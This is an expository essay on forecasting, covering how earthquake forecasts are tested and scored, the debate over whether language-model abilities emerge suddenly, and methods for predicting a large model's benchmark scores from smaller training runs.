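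One team found an error in its forecast and sent a corrected version in November 2006. The organizers kept the original in the competition and scored the new version only on later earthquakes.

The main score is the log-likelihood, which measures how probable the forecast made the actual outcome:

score = Σ (n ln λ − λ − ln n!)

For each cell, λ is the expected number of earthquakes and n is the number that occurred. Suppose one team expects 0.02 earthquakes in a cell and another expects 0.01. If an earthquake strikes there, the first team gains ln 2, or about 0.69, over the second. The −λ term lowers a team's score by one for each earthquake it expects, which stops teams from winning by raising their numbers everywhere. The information gain is the difference between two forecasts' scores, divided by the number of earthquakes.

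Thirty-one earthquakes struck during the five-year test. *Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models I* (Zechar, Schorlemmer and colleagues, 2013) found that the best of the 17 forecasts was a smoothed map of where earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above had happened since 1981. Small earthquakes therefore helped forecast where larger ones were likely, but not when, because the map didn't change during the test.

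The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) took over the experiment, extended it to Italy, Japan, New Zealand and the western Pacific, and also tested daily forecasts. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams handed over their code and a testing center ran it every day without them, so they could no longer change a setting after a week of poor forecasts.

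### The Molchan diagram

RELM did not accept yes-or-no alarms, so researchers had to test them another way. Hit rates and false-alarm rates can mislead because a permanent alarm over a whole region never misses an earthquake and, over a long enough period, is never false. In *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, Molchan (2008) instead plots the share of earthquakes missed against the share of time, or of time and area, under alarm.

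Take 1,000 days with ten earthquakes, and a forecaster who can set the alarm threshold anywhere:

| Threshold | Days under alarm | Earthquakes missed | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 20 (2%) | 7 (70%) | 15 |
| Medium | 100 (10%) | 5 (50%) | 5 |
| Loose | 400 (40%) | 2 (20%) | 2 |
| Always on | 1,000 (100%) | 0 | 1 |

The probability gain is the share of earthquakes caught divided by the share of time under alarm. Random alarms that cover 10% of the time should catch about 10% of the earthquakes. If we plot the share of earthquakes missed against the share of time under alarm, random guessing follows the diagonal from no alarms, where every earthquake is missed, to constant alarm, where none are. A useful method stays well below that line. In Kagan's test, VAN missed 81% of the earthquakes with about 9% of time and area under alarm, for a gain of 2.1. The crude clustering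 rule had a gain of 3.2.

If a test counts every square kilometer equally, a permanent alarm over California's known faults will score misleadingly well. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to weight each place by its rate of past earthquakes. An alarm over a busy fault then counts as more coverage than one of the same size over a quiet valley.

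### A forecast built from aftershocks

The standard model of clustering is the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, or ETAS. Every earthquake in it can trigger others, which can trigger more, as one infection leads to another. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t is:

rate = μ + Σ K · 10^(α(Mᵢ − M₀)) / (t − tᵢ + c)ᵖ

Here μ is the steady background rate. The sum runs over all past earthquakes. Mᵢ and tᵢ are the magnitude and time of each one, and M₀ is the smallest magnitude the model includes. K, α, c and p are constants that researchers fit to past data. If α is 1, a magnitude 6 earthquake triggers ten times as many earthquakes as a magnitude 5. If p is 1 and c is very small, the triggered rate after ten days is a tenth of the rate after one day. A full model also spreads the triggered earthquakes over the surrounding area.

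In the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence (ETAS) model, the magnitudes of triggered earthquakes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law regardless of the size of the earthquake that triggered them, so a small earthquake occasionally triggers a large one. ETAS therefore produces foreshocks without any special warning signal, which makes it a demanding benchmark for a proposed precursor.

*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, which scored 51,625 daily forecasts that CSEP had collected between 2007 and 2018. The test compared ETAS and its rivals with a good, fixed map of earthquake rates. From January 2009 to September 2010, which included a magnitude 7.2 earthquake and many aftershocks, the original ETAS model had an information gain of nearly 5.85 for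 each cell where an earthquake struck. Assuming the usual natural logarithms, that is like giving those cells about 350 times the probability that the map did. In the quieter period from October 2016 to August 2018, the best ETAS version gained about 1.9, or a factor of about 7. During a few months of 2012 that included a swarm, ETAS had no significant advantage.

Nearly all the models also forecast about the right total number of earthquakes, if the test allows for clustering. But on the days of four major outbreaks, including the magnitude 7.2 earthquake, every available model forecast too few earthquakes. The forecasts came out at midnight, and seismic activity beforehand was not high enough to raise the forecast probabilities much. ETAS is therefore very good at forecasting aftershocks but rarely gives much warning of the first large shock.

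### Is a larger one coming?

In 2019 Laura Gulia and Stefan Wiemer proposed a traffic-light system for judging whether a large earthquake would be followed by a larger one. It tracked b, the number in the Gutenberg–Richter law that had been unusually low before Haicheng. The light turned green, meaning a larger earthquake was unlikely, if b near the fault rose by at least 10% after the earthquake, and red, meaning one was likely, if b fell by at least 10%. They reported an accuracy of 95% on 58 past sequences. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, this accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a light that was always green would also usually be right.

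Kelian Dascher-Cousineau and colleagues tried the method in 2020 on two new earthquake sequences. At Ridgecrest, in California, it roughly worked, but it depended heavily on expert judgment, and most reasonable choices gave an ambiguous result. In Puerto Rico, b fell before the largest earthquake and stayed low afterwards, which wrongly suggested that a still larger one was coming. Two cases are too few to judge the method, but they show that it needs fixed rules before anyone can test it properly.

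### L'Aquila and the problem of low probabilities

The people of L'Aquila had faced the same question in 2009, with much less information. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, had been making unofficial predictions from radon, including a false alarm for the nearby town of Sulmona. Officials wanted to calm people, and one told a television interviewer that the small shocks were favorable because they released energy. This was bad science, since about 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 release only as much energy as one of magnitude 6. After the disaster, a court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced the official's sentence.

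In their 2011 report, Jordan and colleagues explained why such situations are hard to communicate. The chance of a large earthquake can rise by a factor of 100 or more during a swarm and still be below 1% a day. Suppose a town's usual chance is 1 in 100,000 a week, and a swarm raises it to 1 in 1,000. People who hear only that the risk is 100 times normal may think they should leave, while those who hear only that there is a 99.9% chance of no large earthquake that week may ignore the risk. Both statements are accurate, and people need both to make a sensible decision.

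Jordan and colleagues recommended that authorities publish probabilities regularly, including in quiet times, so that people learn what is normal and rumors spread less easily. They also wanted scientists to estimate the danger and civil authorities to decide how to respond, using thresholds for action agreed in advance. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, a family in a fragile stone house might reasonably sleep elsewhere for a few nights. Agencies in Italy, New Zealand and the United States now use ETAS or similar models for official forecasts.

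### Protection without prediction

Most protection against earthquakes doesn't depend on knowing the date, because a strong building is useful whenever the earthquake comes. A hazard map combines a long-term earthquake forecast with a model of how strongly the ground will shake at each place. Engineers then design for a chosen level of shaking, often the level with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or about once in 475 years. The maps can be wrong, particularly if they assume that large earthquakes recur steadily.

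In 2010 a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile, which has strict building codes, killed about 500 people. A magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti the same year released roughly 1/500 as much energy but killed more than 100,000. Construction was a major reason for the difference, though Haiti's earthquake also struck much closer to the country's capital.

Once a rupture has begun, early-warning systems like the one for Japan's bullet trains can give up to a minute's notice of shaking from a distant earthquake. Johnson reports that this is enough time to shut down a nuclear power plant. Suppose nearby instruments detect a shallow earthquake and the system sends an alert six seconds after the earthquake starts. The strong S waves travel at about 3.4 kilometers a second, so a city 100 kilometers away gets about 23 seconds of warning. A town 20 kilometers away, where the shaking is usually much worse,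 gets almost none.

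## The dispute over emergent abilities in language models

AI researchers disagree about whether language models gain abilities suddenly, because an ability that seems to jump under one scoring rule can improve gradually under another. If the scoring causes the jumps, a different scoring rule might let researchers predict them from smaller models.

### Flat lines that turn upward

The dispute goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Wei, Tay and colleagues. They defined emergent abilities by comparing smaller models with larger ones, and gathered examples from many earlier papers. In most of the tests, researchers showed a model a few solved problems and then a new one. The typical score stayed at the level of random guessing through several tenfold increases in training compute, then rose well above it. Some of the abilities they list, with the scale at which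 each appeared, are:

| Test | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA: answering questions truthfully | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
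| Word in Context: understanding a word's meaning in a sentence | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM are all far weaker than current models. GPT-3's two largest versions had 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so even steady progress between those sizes would look like one big step.

The Word in Context benchmark shows how a flat performance curve can mislead. GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM without the major changes those researchers had proposed, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, and PaLM did better than guessing.

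Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict emergent abilities by simply extrapolating from smaller models. This follows only if the forecaster extrapolates the same score, and some other measurement of the same small models might still give a warning. In *Emergence*, a review of the idea across the sciences, McKenzie (2025) treats novelty as the defining feature of emergence and notes that nobody has established whether emergence must also be sudden or unpredictable.

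Wei and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers for six tasks with jumps. The loss was already improving among small models whose scores were still flat. That makes loss a candidate precursor, but it didn't let them predict the scale at which the scores would rise. They also measured it only on tasks that had jumps. Loss improves on most tasks as models grow, so an alarm based on improving loss alone would probably go off for many tasks that never jump.

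Factors other than size also affect whether a model has an ability. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than random guessing, while two larger models, GPT-3 and Google's earlier LaMDA (137 billion parameters), did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's better training data and design may explain the difference. Anyone who tested for these abilities only in models larger than GPT-3 would have missed them in the smaller PaLM.

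### Ten tokens in a row

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that researchers had created many of the jumps through their choice of metric. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. Suppose an answer is n tokens long, and each token is right with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

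chance that the whole answer is right = pⁿ

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.7 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors per answer but barely moves the sharp metric, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and raises the metric by 55 percentage points. A model family that improves steadily can therefore seem to learn nothing for a long time and then suddenly learn the task.

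The formula also connects the score to the scaling law for loss. The loss on a token is −ln p, so the chance of a fully correct answer is e^(−n × loss). If loss falls smoothly and predictably as models grow, the failure rate does too, even if the change looks abrupt on a chart. A forecaster could measure p in small models, extrapolate it to larger ones and raise the result to the nth power.

Tests with few questions make the jump look even sharper. A model with p = 0.5 gets about 1 in 1,000 ten-token answers fully right, so it will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten. A test would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of recording even one correct answer.

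Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When only fully correct answers counted, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer, and performance improved steadily instead. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest model got answers fully right more often than chance would explain. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as pⁿ implies.

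This is good evidence that scoring explains much of the jump in arithmetic. But four models are too few to show much about the shape of a curve, especially when the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Partial credit may also reward something other than the ability to add. The sum of 4,812 and 3,377 is 8,189, and a model that had learned only that the answer is a little over 8,000 would still get credit for the first digit and the length.

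They then looked for jumps across BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, using a score that other researchers had devised:

emergence score = (highest result − lowest result) / typical step between neighboring model sizes

The emergence score divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical step, which is the square root of the median squared change from one model size to the next. The score is negative if results get worse with size. Results of 25, 26, 25, 26 and 60 score 35, while a steady climb through 25, 34, 42, 51 and 60 scores about 4. Of 39 metrics, at most five showed possible jumps. In a separate list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, two sharp metrics accounted for more than 92% of the jumps. One gives credit only when the answer matches the target text exactly, and the other only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. The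 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used those two metrics, because widely used metrics will account for many of the jumps in any such list.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also point out that with so many tests, metrics and model families, some jumps will appear by chance. They put the number of combinations at about a million, although their own figures of 220 tests, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000. Either number is large enough to support their point. The "fishing expeditions" for earthquake precursors have the same problem, and so does a search for a metric that makes a jump disappear.

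Finally, they created jumps on purpose in vision models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff jumped, as if the networks had suddenly gained the ability to rebuild images. They got similar jumps by crediting image classifiers only when the classifiers identified every handwritten character in a set. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model.

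The paper claims only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and states that it does not rule out real ones. Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists objected that the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

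### Whether partial credit gives a warning

Forecasters can use a smooth metric as a warning only if they choose it beforehand and know what value of it corresponds to success. For simple tasks, they can calculate that value with the pⁿ formula. For example, a ten-token answer is more likely right than wrong once the per-token accuracy, p, passes 0.93.

But small errors in forecasting p matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to reach p = 0.95 and it reaches 0.99. On a ten-step task, the model succeeds 90% of the time instead of the expected 60%. On a hundred-step task, it succeeds 37% of the time instead of 0.6%.

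For dangerous capabilities, a sharp metric that gives credit only for complete success may be the right one. If breaking into a computer system takes ten steps, an attacker who can do only nine of them doesn't get in. Going from 90% to 99% reliability on each step would turn an attacker who usually fails into one who usually succeeds, and the system's owner would notice a sudden change even if the model had improved gradually. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo themselves note that the best metric may depend on human preferences. This calculation underestimates how often some attacks would succeed, though, because an attacker can often notice and fix a mistake or try again.

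### A threshold in the loss

Some jumps still appear when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted the models' scores against their loss on the training text rather than their size. Models with equal loss got about the same scores, even when one was small and trained for a long time and the other was larger and trained more briefly.

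On eight of their 12 tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, a set of math word problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, the models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, when their scores began to climb. Du and colleagues had trained 28 of the models on no more than 500 billion tokens each. All 28 stayed close to chance on the four tests, so someone who had only those models would have seen no sign of improvement.

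They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth metrics. The probability that the models gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the threshold. The other metric, the Brier score, did improve earlier, and the reason is instructive. It adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better:

Brier score = Σ (probability given to an option − 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is wrong)²

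On a question with four options, a model that gives each option a probability of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.75, while one that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, without learning any answers. Before the threshold, Du and colleagues' models had Brier scores no better than 0.75.

The evidence for a real threshold is limited. The smooth metrics were tried only on the two multiple-choice exams, so the jump in GSM8K could still be an effect of scoring. A jump on a multiple-choice exam may also partly reflect a model learning the answer format, which is how *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) explains the jump in MMLU. If so, a model could have had some of the knowledge well before its score jumped.

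Du and colleagues redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This could in principle give developers a useful warning, since they can forecast loss quite well. But Du and colleagues found their loss threshold of 2.2 using models that had already crossed it, and it applies only to their own training text and tokenizer.

A forecast of the model size at which an ability appears also depends heavily on the exact loss threshold. Suppose that loss can never fall below 1.7, that a model with 1 billion parameters is 1.0 above this floor, and that each tenfold increase in size halves the gap. The loss reaches 2.2 at 10 billion parameters, so a forecaster who estimates the threshold at 2.2 would predict that the ability appears at that size. If the true threshold is 2.1, the ability doesn't appear until about 21 billion.

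### Probability that moves between wrong answers

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast even when there is no threshold. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced where the predictability disappears, using five model families and 12 benchmarks. They broke the scoring into steps:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next.
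2. Convert this to an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, to get the correct answer's share.
4. Mark the question as right if the correct option has the largest share.

For each question, they measured how closely the result of each step tracked training compute. On the ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at step 1. Step 2 did not change the ranking of models. The share fell to about 40% at step 3 and further at step 4.

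Scores become harder to predict when the calculation includes the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if each of the three wrong options gets 0.2, but not if one of them gets 0.6. A larger model may give more probability to the correct option and even more to a tempting wrong one, so its score falls although it has improved by the measure in step 1. Averaging over many questions does not fix this, because such shifts don't reliably cancel out.

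Switching to the Brier score didn't help much either, because it also depends on the wrong options. This is an important qualification to the 2023 argument, in which the Brier score had turned LaMDA's jumps into smooth curves, because it shows that a smooth metric isn't always predictable. All three researchers behind that argument also worked on the later paper.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately. This might work, because on several benchmarks the probabilities of the correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude. The researchers leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends accurately.

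### Easy and hard questions

An average score can also stay flat because two trends cancel each other. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) tested 56 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with reported jumps. It grouped the questions by difficulty and used a smooth metric based on the correct option's share of the probability. As models grew, performance on hard questions got worse and then improved, while performance on easy questions improved, got worse and then improved again. Below a certain scale, the two trends roughly offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat. It rose sharply once performance on the easy questions began to improve for the second time.

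One of the hard MMLU questions is about what the second law of thermodynamics says heat *doesn't* do. On average, small models assigned a probability of 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the negation, and only 0.18 to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy". A model that learns some physics but still overlooks the word "doesn't" will do worse on this question than one that guesses, while a larger model that handles the negation will do much better.

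However, part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They defined easy questions as those on which models below the jump did well on average, so luck alone would create "easy" and "hard" groups of questions for those models. One of the easiest questions asks roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models assigned an average probability of 0.44 to the correct answer, 90%. That answer was also the first option and the highest of the four, and a preference for first options or high numbers would produce the same result.

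Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, using only models below the jump, then extended both curves, averaged them and converted the result to accuracy. On three benchmarks, the method predicted the rise better than fitting a single S-shaped curve to the overall score.

This is more useful than explaining a jump after it has happened, but it isn't a prospective test. Wu and Lo identified the start of each jump by eye, after seeing the larger models' results, and used it to decide which models counted as small. They also chose curve shapes to match the pattern they had seen. A forecaster with only the small models' results wouldn't know how close the jump was, or whether one was coming. To estimate a false-alarm rate, someone would have to fix the method in advance and apply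 it to many benchmarks, including some where performance stayed flat.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies suggest that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not all. Zhao and colleagues found that training runs that differ only in the random seed can split into two groups, one with a skill and one without it, even under a smooth metric. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) found that a steady decline in overall loss can hide abrupt improvements on groups of similar examples.

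Sudden jumps are only one reason that forecasts fail. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found reliable scaling in only 39% of tasks. In the other 28 tasks, scores either got worse with scale, went up and down, were too noisy, showed no trend or improved suddenly.

Textbook accounts still differ in emphasis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the 2023 argument in its simple form, that sharp metrics jump while the underlying measures change smoothly and predictably. This argument fits the arithmetic results much better than the multiple-choice ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes jumps caused by a threshold in the metric from those where a new mechanism forms inside the model. It also allows for finite-size transitions, which resemble the freezing of a liquid but are less sharp because the system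 is limited in size. It defines emergence relative to the metric, the test data and the series of models, so it makes little sense to ask whether an ability is emergent without specifying all three. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, covers methods for detecting such transitions and possible internal precursors.

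Lourie and colleagues, writing in October 2026, accept that well-chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it. They avoid the problem by studying loss. They rely on a 2025 finding, which broadens Du and colleagues' result, that models trained on the same data have about the same capabilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size or architecture.

This helps a developer who wants to reproduce a known ability more cheaply, because an existing model with the same loss shows what to expect. But the developer still has to extrapolate to predict what a model will be able to do when its loss is lower than that of any earlier model trained on the same data.

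## Predicting a large model's scores from smaller training runs

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also published forecasts of the model's performance based on much smaller models. These were among the first public forecasts of a leading model's abilities that the developer had fixed before seeing the results. Most later work either extends OpenAI's approach or finds cases where it fails.

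### The GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes successful forecasts of loss and of programming ability. For the loss forecast, OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their final losses:

loss = aCᵇ + c

Here C is training compute, b is a negative number that sets how fast the loss falls, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

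For programming, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of 164 problems that each ask for a short Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. From models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI fitted:

average of −ln(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ

α and k are positive constants. Suppose that the left side is 4 for a model with 1/1,000 of the target's compute, and that each tenfold increase in compute halves it. The typical pass rate then goes from 2% to 14%, 37% and finally 61%. A smooth law can therefore predict what looks like a sudden improvement, but only if the small models succeed often enough for someone to measure their pass rates.

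Because of that condition, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. It sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them, and published a chart for only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. But success would have been most surprising on the 15 excluded problems, so the test provides little evidence about abilities that small models lack.

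The formula also predicts an average of the logarithms of pass rates, which isn't the share of problems the model will solve. If a model's pass rates on two problems are 90% and 10%, their average is 50%, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to 30%.

OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions for GPT-4 before training finished, using only information from before training began. The test was therefore prospective, although OpenAI also decided which results to publish. It kept the model's size and compute secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the fit.

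On another task, Hindsight Neglect, extrapolating from smaller models' scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline for GPT-4. The task comes from a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. For example, someone who risks $900 for a 10% chance of winning $5 has made a bad bet even if they win. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this task as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

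### From compute to loss to score

Most later forecasts go through loss, because loss is easier to extrapolate than a test score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, use a typical two-step method. They begin with the usual scaling law for model size and data, but apply it to task loss, the model's average error in predicting the text of the correct answers. An S-shaped curve then converts the task loss, L, into a score:

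score = s₀ + r / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here s₀ is the score a model would get by guessing, r is the gap between s₀ and the best possible score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between those two scores, and k sets how steep the curve is. The forecaster fits the scaling law and the S-curve to small models, uses the scaling law to predict the large model's loss from its size and amount of data, and then uses the S-curve to predict its score from that loss.

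A small error in the loss can become a large error in the score. Take a test with four options per question, so that guessing gets 25%, and let r be 75 points, k be 12 and L₀ be 0.8. Suppose that the forecast loss is always 0.05 too high:

| Forecast loss | True loss | Forecast score | True score | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.15 | 25.6% | 26.1% | 0.5 points |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 62.5% | 73.4% | 10.9 points |
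| 0.40 | 0.35 | 99.4% | 99.7% | 0.3 points |

The curve's slope peaks at rk/4, which is 225 points per unit of loss in this example. The method is therefore least accurate while the ability is appearing, which is when people most want a forecast, and most accurate for models that can't do the task at all or have already mastered it.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that such methods usually assume that a model's average loss on ordinary text is enough to predict its score on every task, and that an S-shaped curve relates loss to score. Measuring loss on the task's own answers, as Bhagia and colleagues do, avoids the first assumption but keeps the second.

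### How well the forecasts have done

Bhagia and colleagues trained a ladder, a series of models of increasing size that share one recipe, to predict the scores of two versions of the open model OLMo 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The ladder models had 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Training them took about 1% as much compute as training the two targets. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Over all the tasks they tried, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger one, with large errors on the ARC science questions.

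Meta forecast ARC performance much more accurately for its model Llama 3, which has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a forecast based on small training runs that used up to 10²² operations. Llama 3 itself used 3.8 × 10²⁵, or 3,800 times as many as the largest of those runs. The forecast only slightly underestimated Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge, the harder set of ARC questions.

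But Llama 3 was probably near the top of the S-curve, where errors in the predicted loss hardly change the predicted score. GPT-4 had already scored 96.3% on the same benchmark a year earlier. Meta also published the forecast for this benchmark only, so we can't tell how often the method failed. And to fit the S-curve, Meta added results from its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs and could already answer many of the questions. For an ability that no earlier model had, developers would have no data on the upper part of the curve.

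The broadest of these tests is in Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*. They used a similar ladder to predict OLMo 2's 13-billion-parameter version on 30 benchmarks. They made each forecast twice, once for the usual score and once for the loss on the correct answers. The errors below are percentages of the true value, so a forecast of 40 for a true score of 50 has an error of 20%:

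| Benchmark | What it tests | Error for the usual score | Error for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| SQuAD | Reading | 7.6% | 27.8% |
| HumanEval | Programming | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| ARC Challenge | Science questions | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| MBPP | Programming | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 38.6% | 5.9% |

The prediction for the average score over all 30 benchmarks was off by only 2.3%, but the predictions for math and programming were far off. Those tasks require the model to write out a whole solution, which small models rarely manage. Many dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a computer system, are more like these tasks than like a multiple-choice exam.

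Forecasting the loss was more accurate for 73% of the benchmarks. But someone who correctly forecasts the loss on GSM8K still doesn't know how many problems the model will solve.

Some of the error arises because the large model's score fluctuates slightly from one checkpoint to the next, which no forecast can reliably predict. Heineman and colleagues measured this noise over the last 30 checkpoints and found that noisier benchmarks had larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.65. When they averaged the last few checkpoints of each small model before fitting the curves, the forecasts improved on 20 of the 30 benchmarks.

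A developer may only want to know which of two training datasets is better, not what score a large model will get. Heineman and colleagues tested whether small models are enough for this by ranking datasets with models of 150 million parameters and comparing the order with that from models of 1 billion. The two rankings agreed on 89% of dataset pairs for MMLU but only 46% for GSM8K, slightly worse than chance. Comparing losses instead of scores raised the GSM8K figure to 77%.

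Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues use a simpler method in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Without first predicting the loss, they fit the logarithm of accuracy directly to compute with a power law, much as OpenAI did for HumanEval. They report that this extrapolates better than the two-step method, in which errors compound. The direct method requires a fixed ratio of training data to parameters, and small models that already score above chance.

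Without such models, a direct fit can be badly wrong, because a small difference in low scores can greatly change the forecast. Suppose a small model solves 1 problem in 1,000 and the next size up solves 10. An S-curve through those two points, running from 0 to 100%, predicts a score of 91% three sizes above the second model. If the second model had solved 3 problems instead of 10, the prediction would be 8%.

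van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found real cases like this. When they fitted a curve to the two smallest models in a family called Qwen2.5, it predicted a score of nearly 100% on a math competition for the version with 32 billion parameters, which actually scored 12%. Errors can go the other way too. For a model that got 25.9% on GSM8K, the standard method gave a forecast 13 points too low.

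### Forecasts from other people's models

A forecaster can also use models that others have already trained. Observational scaling laws, which researchers introduced in 2024, rely on the published scores of about 100 public models. They assume that a few underlying abilities, such as language understanding, reasoning and programming, explain most benchmark scores, and that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities:

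underlying ability = f · log(compute) + g

score = S-curve of a weighted sum of the underlying abilities

f and g are constants for each family. Within a family, the underlying abilities rise very regularly, and log compute explains over 90% of the variation.

This method is cheap, covers a wide range of abilities, and lets a forecaster see how scores rise in models much larger than any they could afford to train. But its assumption about efficiency is strong. A developer who trains heavily on computer code might get a model that programs far better than its general reasoning would suggest, and a weighting fitted to older model families would miss this.

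The two approaches can work together. Delphi is a series of open models of increasing size from a project called Marin, the largest with 25 billion parameters. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page about one of the smaller models, a forecast registered in advance predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of that model's compute. This is strong evidence that loss is predictable, and outsiders can check it because the models are public. To forecast benchmark scores, however, the project, like Meta, needed models that already had the ability. Its own small models did no better than chance, so it had to fit the S-curve to other developers' models.

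### How many tasks scale predictably

The finding that only 39% of tasks scale reliably comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, which reanalyzed 46 tasks from an earlier study of small models. In the 18 well-behaved cases, scores follow a simple function of the loss, x:

score = a · e^(cx) + b

Some of the other 28 could still be forecast, because they followed an S-curve, which the two-step method can handle if the small models' scores have already started to rise. But the 39% may also be too high, since it's easier to see that a completed curve is smooth than to predict the rest of an unfinished one.

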